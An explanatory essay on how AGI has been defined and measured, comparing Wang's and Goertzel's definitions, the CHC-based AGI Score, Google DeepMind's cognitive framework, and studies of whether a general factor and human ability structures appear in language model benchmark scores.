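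For Wang, intelligence is the ability to adapt while working with too little knowledge and time. A doctor in a crowded emergency room does this when she treats a patient whose symptoms she has never seen while two more wait. She has no time to read everything relevant, so she relies on her experience and adjusts as she learns more. A program that sorts a list has no intelligence by this definition, however useful it is, because it has a complete procedure and enough time to run it.

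Wang's definition requires a system to adapt with "insufficient" resources, not just limited ones. A system with merely limited resources could refuse every task outside its range, which the definition does not allow. Bennett summarizes the definition as adaptation with limited resources, which loses this distinction.

Wang also counts an attempt to adapt as adaptation, whether or not it succeeds. A driver who leaves home earlier after a week of traffic jams has adapted, even if the road turns out to be empty.

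Wang's view differs from Legg and Hutter's, whose best possible agent, AIXI, has unlimited computing power. He argues that people do not consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility and picking the best. He considers their definition an answer to a different question rather than a wrong one.

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a system's skill at a given moment from the rate at which its skill changes. Suppose one program scores 90 on a test every year, while another scores 20, then 40, then 60. The first is more skilled, but the second is more intelligent in Wang's sense. Among people, a high score suggests fast learning because everyone starts with similar innate abilities. Programs start with different abilities, so Wang thinks it makes no sense to give them human IQ tests, and he doubts that any fixed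 set of problems could measure their intelligence. His view is close to Chollet's, but he considers the original ARC puzzles too dependent on vision.

*Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, accepts much of his account but gives success at tasks a slightly larger role, which is closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. The objection is reasonable because, on Wang's definition alone, a system that keeps adapting and keeps failing could count as intelligent, and few people would use the word that way.

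### Goertzel: weighting the world an agent lives in

Goertzel kept Legg and Hutter's approach of adding up rewards but changed the weights. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, wanted a measure that suits people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialized. He called it pragmatic general intelligence:

$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu, g, T} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

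Here ν is the weight of an environment μ, and γ is the weight of a goal *g* in that environment. *V* is the reward that agent π can expect from pursuing the goal over a time interval *T*. The term τ is 1 if an interval of that length makes sense for the goal and 0 otherwise. For example, ten minutes is long enough to evaluate making a cup of coffee but not raising a child.

A second version, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides each reward by the computing resources, *Q*, that the agent used to get it. Let *w* be the product of the three weighting terms ν, γ and τ, and let 𝔼[1/*Q*] be the average of 1/*Q* when the amount of computing varies. Then

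$$\Pi_{\text{Eff}}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu, g, T} w_{\mu,g,T}\; V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{Q}\right]$$

Suppose the setting is a household where making coffee has a weight of 0.5, tidying 0.4 and chess 0.1. The figures are invented.

| Agent | Coffee | Tidying | Chess | Pragmatic score | Computing used | Efficient score | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
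| Small robot | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Large robot | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 4 | 0.21 | 1.25 |

The large robot is better at everything the small one does, but it uses four times as much computation and scores lower on efficiency. In a chess club, where chess might have a weight of 0.9 and the other tasks 0.05 each, the engine would score 0.90 and the small robot 0.075. Both of Goertzel's scores therefore depend on the chosen setting.

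The last column is a separate measure of breadth. It is calculated by finding the share of an agent's success that comes from each task and taking the entropy of those shares, which is higher when they are more even. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) restates this measure along with the others. Breadth ignores how large the successes are. An agent that achieved only 1% on each household task would have a breadth of 1.36, more than the large robot's, so breadth is informative only alongside a performance score.

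Goertzel's formula weights environments and goals, but nobody has written down the weights for ordinary human life. That gap led the roadmap's contributors, including Goertzel, to write lists. Their scenarios amount to a hand-picked sample of the environments and goals that the formula would weight. By 2021, Goertzel described intelligence as open-ended and not measurable by a single number.

### The scenarios in 2026

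GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come close to the video-game scenario, but the ARC-AGI-3 games wait for the player to move. The roadmap also included real-time games, and a model that thinks for a minute between moves would lose at *Pong*.

The best AI systems are far past the academic level of the school scenario. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. But Adams and colleagues asked for a student that starts with a few basic concepts and progresses through a textbook using the methods taught in it. A model already trained on the subject could solve the last chapter's problems on the first day, so the test would show its knowledge but not that it had learned anything in class. The surveys of classmates would still be worth doing, because exam results reveal little about how a system affects the people it studies with.

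Similarly, psychologists have used versions of the story about Sam and the ball since the 1980s, and a language model's training data almost certainly includes many of them. A correct answer from the model is therefore weaker evidence that it understands other minds than the same answer from a four-year-old would be.

Early picture books may be a harder test for models than the textbook. Most of the mistakes that models made in *Humanity's First Exam* were visual, often about positions and directions. A robot making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen must also judge positions and directions, and it needs hands that can pour. Language models have made their greatest gains on tests taken on a screen, which offer little evidence about the coffee scenario. Adams and colleagues thought this scenario would be extremely difficult to cheat at, because the only economical way to pass would be to build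 a machine that could learn household chores in general.

The roadmap covers human development from infancy to adulthood, and language models started near the adult end. The roadmap partly allowed for this, because it set no order and let human helpers see and hear for the system in the classroom. Its premise was that a sufficiently rich set of tasks would push developers toward systems with the whole range of human competence. Training on enormous amounts of text turned out to be another way to pass many of the school tasks. It also produced systems that meet the requirement Watson failed, since one model can write, program and play games without being reprogrammed. Laird and Wray also required a system to learn continually over a long existence. Commercial language models generally do not update their weights as people use them, so what they learn on one job lasts only as long as they have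 access to notes or records of it.

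## How do definitions based on human cognitive abilities score an AI system?

Contributors to the AGI roadmap chose its fourteen areas by intuition. Two later proposals, the AGI Score (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) and Google DeepMind's cognitive framework (March 2026), take their lists from research on human abilities. Both compare an AI system with people on ten abilities, but they differ in which people they compare against, how they combine the results and who does the grading.

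### The three levels of CHC theory

Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory keeps the three levels of Carroll's survey, with the *g* factor at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow abilities at the bottom. A narrow ability is specific enough to test with one kind of question.

| Broad ability | Narrow ability | A task that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Induction | Find the rule behind a grid of shapes and supply the missing one |
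| Fluid reasoning | General sequential reasoning | Draw the conclusion that follows from a list of premises |
| Working memory capacity | Memory span | Repeat "dog, 7, apple, 3, chair" in order |
| Retrieval fluency | Word fluency | List words that rhyme with "tone" for 60 seconds |
| Auditory processing | Phonetic coding | Say "glint" without the "l" |
| Processing speed | Perceptual speed | Find every "t" in a passage as fast as possible |

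The middle level groups narrow abilities whose test scores correlate more than *g* alone would predict. For example, people who are quick to find rhymes also tend to be quick to think of uses for a pencil, so psychologists place both abilities under retrieval fluency. Spearman had seen the same pattern in his Latin and French exercises. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have followed the CHC model, explicitly or implicitly, since the 2000s.

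### From theory to points

Informally, the AGI Score defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills such as movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the lower two levels of CHC theory and drop the top one. In people, a test of fluid reasoning predicts performance on most other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume that this holds for AI, so they give each of ten broad abilities 10 points. They also redraw some boundaries between abilities. For example, their "speed" combines processing speed with reaction speed and some movement speed.

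Each ability splits into parts with their own points. These are the full profiles of OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

| Ability | Parts and their points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture (2 each) | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus (2 each) | 4 | 10 |
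| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, understanding other minds 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, combining senses 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or design 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generating images and video 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
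| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, music 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten quick tasks (1 each) | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **100** | **27** | **57** |

The first version of the paper reported 58% for GPT-5. The extra point came from working memory, which had 5 points in the summary table although its parts added up to 4.

Many of the points depend on a threshold. A system earns all four points for avoiding hallucinations if it makes things up less than 5% of the time on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, without using search, and none otherwise. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, it must score above 80% on each of five tests, so a system that scored 95% on four of them and 79% on reading clock faces would get none.

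The points within each ability also show how much the weights depend on judgment. Planning is worth 1 point, the same as quickly drawing circles with a virtual mouse. Hendrycks and colleagues link the 1-point adaptation test to ARC-AGI-3 and the 4-point induction test to the original ARC puzzles. The skills the ARC tests measure therefore make up roughly 5% of the AGI Score, although ARC Prize considers them the main thing AI lacks.

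### Who decides whether a task is solved?

The AGI Score is based on a list of task descriptions, not a dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues name existing tests for many tasks, but they usually treat passing as necessary but not sufficient. Evaluators should use the best tests available at the time and judge whether the system can really do the task. They should also reword questions, because a company may have trained its model on the originals.

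This keeps the definition from going out of date when a benchmark becomes too easy or leaks, but two careful graders can publish different scores for the same model. Hendrycks and colleagues accept these differences and leave readers to decide whose judgment is reasonable. The induction test is hard for outsiders to repeat because it uses two private sets of Raven's matrices, which are grids of shapes with one missing.

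The matrices also show that a score of 100% describes someone more able than most people. A system does the puzzles once in words and once as pictures, and each time it gets 1 point for scoring between the 50th and 90th percentiles of people and 2 points for the 90th or above. Nine out of ten people would therefore miss full marks. A system also gets points for producing images and short videos, such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which nobody can do without equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is a higher standard than having a college degree. They scored two models and no people, so a typical graduate's score is unknown.

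### Long-term memory storage, from task to points

Long-term memory storage is the ability to take in new information and keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues divide its 10 points among nine tasks:

| Part | Task | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associations | Link information across senses | Hear several voices, each with a name, and later name the speaker | 2 |
| Associations | Remember preferences | Keep using the Oxford comma a week after the user asked for it | 1 |
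| Associations | Remember a procedure | Clean up a dataset with steps the user taught a week earlier | 1 |
| Meaning | Recall a story | Answer questions about the plot of a 3,000-word story | 1 |
| Meaning | Recall a film | Explain why a character acted as they did | 1 |
| Meaning | Recall events | Say whether the user mentioned one topic before another | 1 |
| Exact recall | Short sequence | Reproduce a phone number or a limerick | 1 |
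| Exact recall | Set | Name the items on a list of 10 to 20 words | 1 |
| Exact recall | Design | Redraw a circuit diagram | 1 |

The tester presents the material in one session and asks about it in another, usually after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Without the break, a model could reread the material in its input, and the test would measure working memory.

On the word list, the system must recall at least 90% of the words, and at least 90% of the words it gives must be correct. If the list has 20 words and the system gives 19, of which 18 are correct, it has recalled 90% of the list with about 95% accuracy, so it earns the point. If it gives all 20 words plus five that aren't on the list, its accuracy is only 80% and it fails.

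GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all nine tasks. A newer system would be harder to grade because many AI products can save notes between sessions. The rules ban external tools, such as internet search, but do not mention a system's own notes. Five of the ten points involve only text, and a model that could look up a saved phone number or preference might earn all five. If the grader counts the notes as a tool, the model earns none of those five points.

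The 48-hour delay is also less clear for a machine than for a person. A person experiences events during those two days that compete with the memory, but a model that no one uses between sessions processes nothing. The tester therefore has to give it other material in between, and the difficulty of the task depends on how much.

### What moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* attributes the rise mainly to support for images and audio, a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and better mathematics. In the table, vision and hearing account for 10 points of the rise and mathematics for 6, but the largest gain in any one ability was 7 points, in on-the-spot reasoning. More than half of GPT-5's total, 29 points out of 57, comes from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics,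 the areas that training on large amounts of text helps most.

Moderate changes to the weights would not change GPT-5's score much. Without the speed tests, it would score 54 out of 90, or 60%. If long-term memory storage counted double, it would score 57 out of 110, or 52%.

In August 2026, the project website run by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published an AGI Score for a 2026 model. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it would earn the adaptation point, and models that solve more than 90% of the harder grid puzzles would probably do better on induction. Together, these gains would add at most 3 points to GPT-5's total. AI Frontiers describes visual processing and continual learning as the largest remaining obstacles, and these two areas account for 16 of the 43 points GPT-5 is missing.

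### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strength in one ability hides a weakness in another. Their main example is the use of a long context window in place of long-term memory. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into the model's input and get answers like those of someone who has worked on the project for months. The model retains none of this in the next session, so the programmer has to paste the code in again.

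"A Definition of AGI" argues that using a long context window in place of long-term memory takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and fails when a job lasts for days or weeks. For example, a hypothetical AI agent that produces 150,000 tokens of records a day would fill a million-token context window in about a week. It would then have to cut or summarize its records, and might lose detail that matters later.

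Their second example is search. A model that often misremembers facts can give better answers by looking them up. But searching does not make its own recall more reliable, and a search engine has no record of what a particular user said in an earlier conversation.

In the ARC-AGI-3 results, Astra with the adapter used working memory in place of long-term memory, and this contortion was good enough for games that last hundreds of moves. People also compensate for their limits, and a surgeon who uses a checklist isn't considered less able. A workaround is misleading mainly when people assume that it will also work on much longer jobs, and the argument about tasks that take days or weeks is the strongest reason to think it won't.

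### Ninety percent or zero

A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth scores 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that lacks only long-term memory storage, and say it would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited it. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the scores for separate abilities.

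A geometric mean treats the same system very differently. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages that includes both methods:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the score on ability *i* and *n* is the number of abilities. With *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. The lower *p* is, the more a low score on one ability reduces the result. Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

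| System | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 38% |
| All ten abilities at 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (first version of its scores) | 58% | 0% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |

The strict geometric mean gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score, so it doesn't reflect the progress between them. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. That figure depends heavily on the replacement value, since one billionth would give 8% and 1% would give 39%. The last column of the table has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

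Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where its Pro version scored about 18%, and takes this as a sign that the stricter measure is more realistic. The agreement was probably a coincidence, because several models now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, but a model that still stored no long-term memories could not score above about 38% on Fourati's measure, even if it were perfect at everything else.

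A better argument for the stricter averages is that they show which improvements matter most. If GPT-5's long-term memory storage rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, its ordinary average would rise by only 3 points, to 61%. Its geometric mean, calculated using Fourati's replacement for zero, would rise from 16% to 55%.

The choice of average affects any claim that a system is 58% or 90% of the way to AGI, but not what counts as AGI under the definition, because a score of 100% means every task is solved whichever method is used.

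### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out Google DeepMind's proposal. Shane Legg is one of them, and where universal intelligence gave human tasks no special status, this framework takes people as its reference point. The researchers think that earlier efforts, including the AGI Score, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance. Their list draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychology:

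| Faculty | Some of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Counting objects in a scene, understanding speech |
| Generation | Writing, speaking, moving a body or robot |
| Attention | Ignoring distractions, noticing sudden changes |
| Learning | Picking up a skill by watching someone else |
| Memory | Remembering to do something later, discarding outdated facts |
| Reasoning | Deduction, analogy, finding the likeliest explanation |
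| Metacognition | Judging how likely one's own answer is to be right |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back a habitual response |
| Problem solving | Solving new problems, forming scientific hypotheses |
| Social cognition | Working out what others believe, cooperating, negotiating |

Problem solving and social cognition are composites that draw on several of the other abilities. The researchers call the list a starting point and expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit it. They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any one of the ten will fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but they say this still needs testing.

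To evaluate a system, testers first give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it can't have seen. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and should otherwise be representative of the population. Finally, testers calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties. These percentages form its cognitive profile, and there is no overall score.

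The researchers describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as likely to perform well in many real situations. Many ordinary, capable people would not meet this standard because they would fall below the median on at least one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰) would be above the median on all ten. The real share must be higher because human abilities are positively correlated.

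The researchers leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and want testers to measure it across all ten faculties instead. They also prefer to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because people use the whole system and companies rarely disclose its parts. They accept that this causes problems. For example, when a system looks up a historical date, the test measures its ability to search the internet and not its memory.

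### The missing tests

Good tests exist for some of the faculties, but Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for others. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a Kaggle contest to fill the five largest gaps, which were in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Anyone could submit a benchmark between March 17 and April 16, 2026. The $200,000 prize fund offered $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. According to *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an account by an entrant in the executive functions track, the motive was that current benchmarks mix recall with reasoning.

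Google DeepMind planned to announce the results on June 1, but there is little public information about them. The company also does not appear to have published a cognitive profile of a real model, and the three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems.

### How the two proposals differ

| | AGI Score | Google DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard | A well-educated adult who has mastered every task on the list | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education |
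| How people enter the test | Mostly through fixed pass marks | They take the same tasks as the system |
| Combined result | The sum of ten abilities, 0% to 100% | None, only a percentile for each faculty |
| Who grades | Anyone, using judgment and the best available tests | Testers, with an independent auditor |
| Tools | Mostly banned | Built-in tools allowed, and people get the same ones |
| Results so far | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | No published profile |

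These choices can change how close a system appears to AGI. Suppose an assistant gets full marks on every part of the AGI Score except long-term memory storage, where it gets zero, and beats 95% of people on nine of DeepMind's faculties but only 10% on learning. Its AGI Score is 90%, but on DeepMind's chart it falls into the group with significant cognitive weaknesses, and Burnell and colleagues would say that it clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

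Adding a good note-taking system to the same assistant could reverse which proposal rates it more favorably. A strict grader of the AGI Score would ignore the notes and leave the total at 90%. DeepMind's testers would count the notes as part of the system and give the human volunteers notebooks too, and the assistant might then score above the median on learning.

The AGI Score takes much less work to use, since one person with access to a model can go through the list. DeepMind's version requires private tests, hundreds or thousands of volunteers and an outside auditor. The auditor is especially important because Google sells its own AI models, and competitors would be very unlikely to accept results from a company that wrote the test, recruited the volunteers and graded its own product.

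## Do theories of human abilities carry over to machines?

The AGI Score and Google DeepMind's framework both assume that the abilities psychologists found in people are also worth looking for in a system that works very differently.

Psychologists found those abilities by studying how people differ. If a hundred adults all get full marks on a clock-reading test, their scores don't vary and so can't correlate with anything. Factor analysis then won't reveal a clock-reading ability, although every adult has one. The method can also group together things that are separate in the mind. Children at good schools tend to be better at both reading and arithmetic, so the two may share a factor even if the brain does them in quite different ways. A factor such as working memory describes a pattern across a population, and it may not correspond to a part of any one person's mind, let alone a part of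 a language model.

### Measurement invariance

A test can compare two groups fairly only if it measures the same thing in both, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 does not mean that the robot is dead.

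A simple version of the idea treats the score on a test item, *X*, as a straight line plus noise:

$$X = \alpha + \lambda\,\xi + \varepsilon$$

Here ξ is the ability the item is meant to measure, λ is the item's loading (how strongly the score depends on that ability), α is the score of someone whose ability is zero, and ε is the noise. Measurement invariance requires that people and machines with the same ξ have the same probability of getting each score.

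In an invented example, people with reasoning ability ξ score an average of 20 + 10ξ out of 100 on a set of published puzzles. A model that met many of the puzzles in its training data might average 70 + ξ, because it recalls most of the answers and hardly needs to reason. If both have an ability of 3, the person averages 50 and the model 73. A tester who applies the human formula to the model's score will estimate its ability at 5.3 instead of 3.

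Besides memorizing answers, a model can score well on a test by using a different process from the one people use. In one memory test, people try to recall a list of 16 words over several rounds. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published human results on this test with those of 54 language models. People recalled 7.2 words in the first round and about 1.5 more in each later round. The models recalled 13.5 in the first round and did not improve, because the list stayed in their input. The test therefore measures learning in people but something closer to copying in models.

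A model's score can look typically human by accident. Personality questionnaires often include opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I am usually quiet", and reverse the scoring of the second. A model that answers 5 out of 5 to both gets a 5 and a 1, which average 3. Human averages in one reference sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that agrees with everything can score like an ordinary person. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models showed this habit, and their answers did not show the five personality factors found in people.

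### A general factor in AI models

The most obvious sign that human factors carry over to machines would be a machine counterpart of *g*. An early study by Ilić and Gignac (2024), *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one. They used scores from Hugging Face, a public site that hosts AI models, and removed near-duplicates to cut a list of 3,862 models to 591. The correlations among 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. One factor explained 66% of the variance in scores, while *g* typically explains 40% to 50% in people.

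Later analyses also found a dominant factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* used 19 models with complete scores on five well-known benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used 156 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* drew on a collection of 39 benchmarks. Hou and colleagues used text versions of psychologists' tasks instead of the usual AI benchmarks.

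| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the main factor | After removing one likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | – |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% | 77% (release date) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | – |
| Epoch AI | Not stated | Up to 39 | About 50% | – |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | 39% | 27% (model size) |

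The percentages depend heavily on which models and tests are in the sample. Among children aged 3 to 18, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both grow with age, but among ten-year-olds the correlation nearly vanishes. Similarly, newer and larger models tend to be better at everything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models with a wide range of release dates will show higher correlations for this reason, and one of its examples includes models from 2019 to 2025.

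Scale explains part of the factor. A model's number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with its general score in the study by Ilić and Gignac, and the logarithm of that number correlated at 0.80 in the study by Hou and colleagues. But a sizable common factor remains after adjusting for size or date, as the last column of the table shows.

None of these studies removes the effect of shared training data. Most companies train on overlapping collections of internet text, and many public models are modified copies of a few originals. Sühr and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may collectively measure a combination of model size and amount of training data, which may or may not deserve the name "intelligence". Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement.

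Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve each one because customers want them all. Epoch AI also found a weak second factor, associated with being better at operating a computer and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. This is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

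The evidence for the "fall" in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* is weaker. The main factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four released after September 2024. The paper acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a change. When models are added to the same analysis one at a time in order of release, the main factor's share never drops below 90%.

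### Do the smaller factors match?

A general factor alone would not justify a list of ten abilities. The list also assumes that tests of the same ability correlate more strongly with each other than with other tests, as rhyming and thinking of uses for a pencil do in people.

Ilić and Gignac sorted their 12 tests into four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. Their model produced negative variances, which are impossible, so they abandoned it. Apart from the general factor, they found only one group, which combined reading with subject knowledge. This is weaker evidence against applying CHC to machines than it looks, because reading and knowledge are also hard to separate in people, with a correlation of 0.91 in one study of 6,701 schoolchildren, and none of the 12 tests was a good measure of fluid reasoning.

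Hou and colleagues tested the grouping more directly. They put their 13 tasks into five groups, such as working memory and cognitive control, and tried to predict a model's score on one task from its scores on the others. If the groups are real, a model's scores on the other memory tasks should help predict its score on the remaining one, beyond what can be predicted from its general level. Using the groups reduced the prediction error by only 3%, and 14.6% of all 600,600 ways of regrouping the tasks did at least as well.

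That could mean the method was too weak to detect real groups. To check, Hou and colleagues simulated 100 sets of scores with groups about as strong as those in human data. In 97 of them, no more than 5% of the random groupings did as well as the true one, so the method would probably have detected human-like groups in the models. The study used 13 tasks converted to text and tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the strongest commercial systems might differ.

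The number of factors is also unsettled. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that Ilić found a single factor, while an earlier study found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling). It adds that AI may need different tests from people, just as tests for children differ from tests for adults.

### The same tests, different mistakes

Uneven scores are the clearest sign that abilities fit together differently in machines than in people. On the AGI Score, GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, a combination that would suggest a brain injury in a person.

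The form of a question also matters more for models. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models Raven's matrices, the puzzles with one missing shape, in a version that replaces shapes with letters and other symbols. The solver either chose from eight options or wrote the answer:

| Solver | Chose from eight options | Wrote the answer |
|---|---|---|
| People (nine for each format) | 43.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
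| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |

On the same puzzles, GPT-5 came last of the three models in one format and first in the other, so a tester's conclusion about which model reasons best would depend on the format.

People and models also struggled with different parts of a task. In one search game, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already ruled out. Eleven people averaged 90% without a record of their moves and 98% with one, so remembering was their main difficulty. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version.

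Hou and colleagues saw a similar contrast on the Stroop task, in which the player must name a color and ignore a conflicting color word. The conflict lowered people's accuracy from 98% to 93% and the models' from 93% to 56%. Reporting only the direction of the effect would hide how much larger it was in the models.

Some of these differences may shrink as models improve. On the Stroop task, most of the gap disappeared among the nine largest models. In the study by Haznitrama and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, unlike the other eight models, had difficulty with roughly the same conditions as people. Neither study tested the latest models, which are stronger.

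Tests of attitudes transfer worse still. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and sometimes pointed the opposite way. This matters less for ability tests, which score whether a model solves a problem, by whatever method, and don't rely on its description of itself.

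Claims that human tests cannot work on machines go beyond the evidence. Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, gave leading models questions labeled with CHC abilities and concluded that applying such frameworks to machines is a category error. But one of the two scoring methods required an exact match, so a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France would fail because the expected answer was just "Paris". The abstract also reports exact-match accuracy on knowledge questions as near zero in one sentence and 100% in another. A bad scoring rule explains most of this, so no theory of machine minds is needed.

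### Is *g* a cause or a summary?

Psychologists disagree about what the factors are, even in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* separates psometric *g*, a statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes people to do well on many tests. The evidence for psychometric *g* is strong. Independently built test batteries produce versions of *g* that correlate above 0.95, and *g* predicts job performance, education and health.

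Scores on different tests can correlate without a single common cause. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that tests may correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small processes. If a mind has 100 unrelated, equally important processes and each test uses 60 of them at random, two tests will share about 36 processes. Their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6, although no general ability exists. Other theories suggest that abilities help one another grow, as when a child who reads well learns more mathematics from books.

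The AGI Score leaves *g* out, so this dispute does not affect it, but it relies on the broad abilities, which are also contested. Carroll's survey listed eight, recent versions of CHC theory list about 16, and Hendrycks and colleagues use ten. They call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition and refer readers to Wasserman (2019) and to Canivez and Youngstrom (2019) for its strengths and limitations.

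Critics of the theory argue that it explains little, makes no testable predictions, and is too closely tied to one test, the Woodcock–Johnson. They add that independent researchers have not consistently reproduced its factors. Their most serious complaint is that nobody has shown that the theory helps teachers identify and support children with learning disabilities. If the boundaries between abilities are this uncertain in people, weighting each of ten abilities at exactly 10% is a convention.

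### The list as a checklist

Hendrycks and colleagues can accept much of this criticism and still defend their definition as a list of tasks. On this view, CHC theory is only a good source of ideas about which tasks to include. If a system can do calculus, follow a film and remember a story two days later, it can do those things whether or not the skills cluster in machines as they do in people.

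The reply works well for a system that passes everything under thorough testing, but less well when a few questions are used to estimate a whole ability. A psychologist who asks about 40 words can estimate a person's vocabulary because people who know those words tend to know many others of similar difficulty. A machine may know those 40 words because they appear in a published test. The tester therefore has to use many more questions, reword them, and vary their format.

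Their paper also aims to find out whether AI systems have the underlying narrow abilities that people have, without compensating for a missing one by other means. A list of passed tests can't establish that, because a system might pass a test by compensating. Good design can sometimes prevent this, as the 48-hour gap in their memory tasks does. If the model may have seen a puzzle in training, the equivalent is to use a new, unpublished one.

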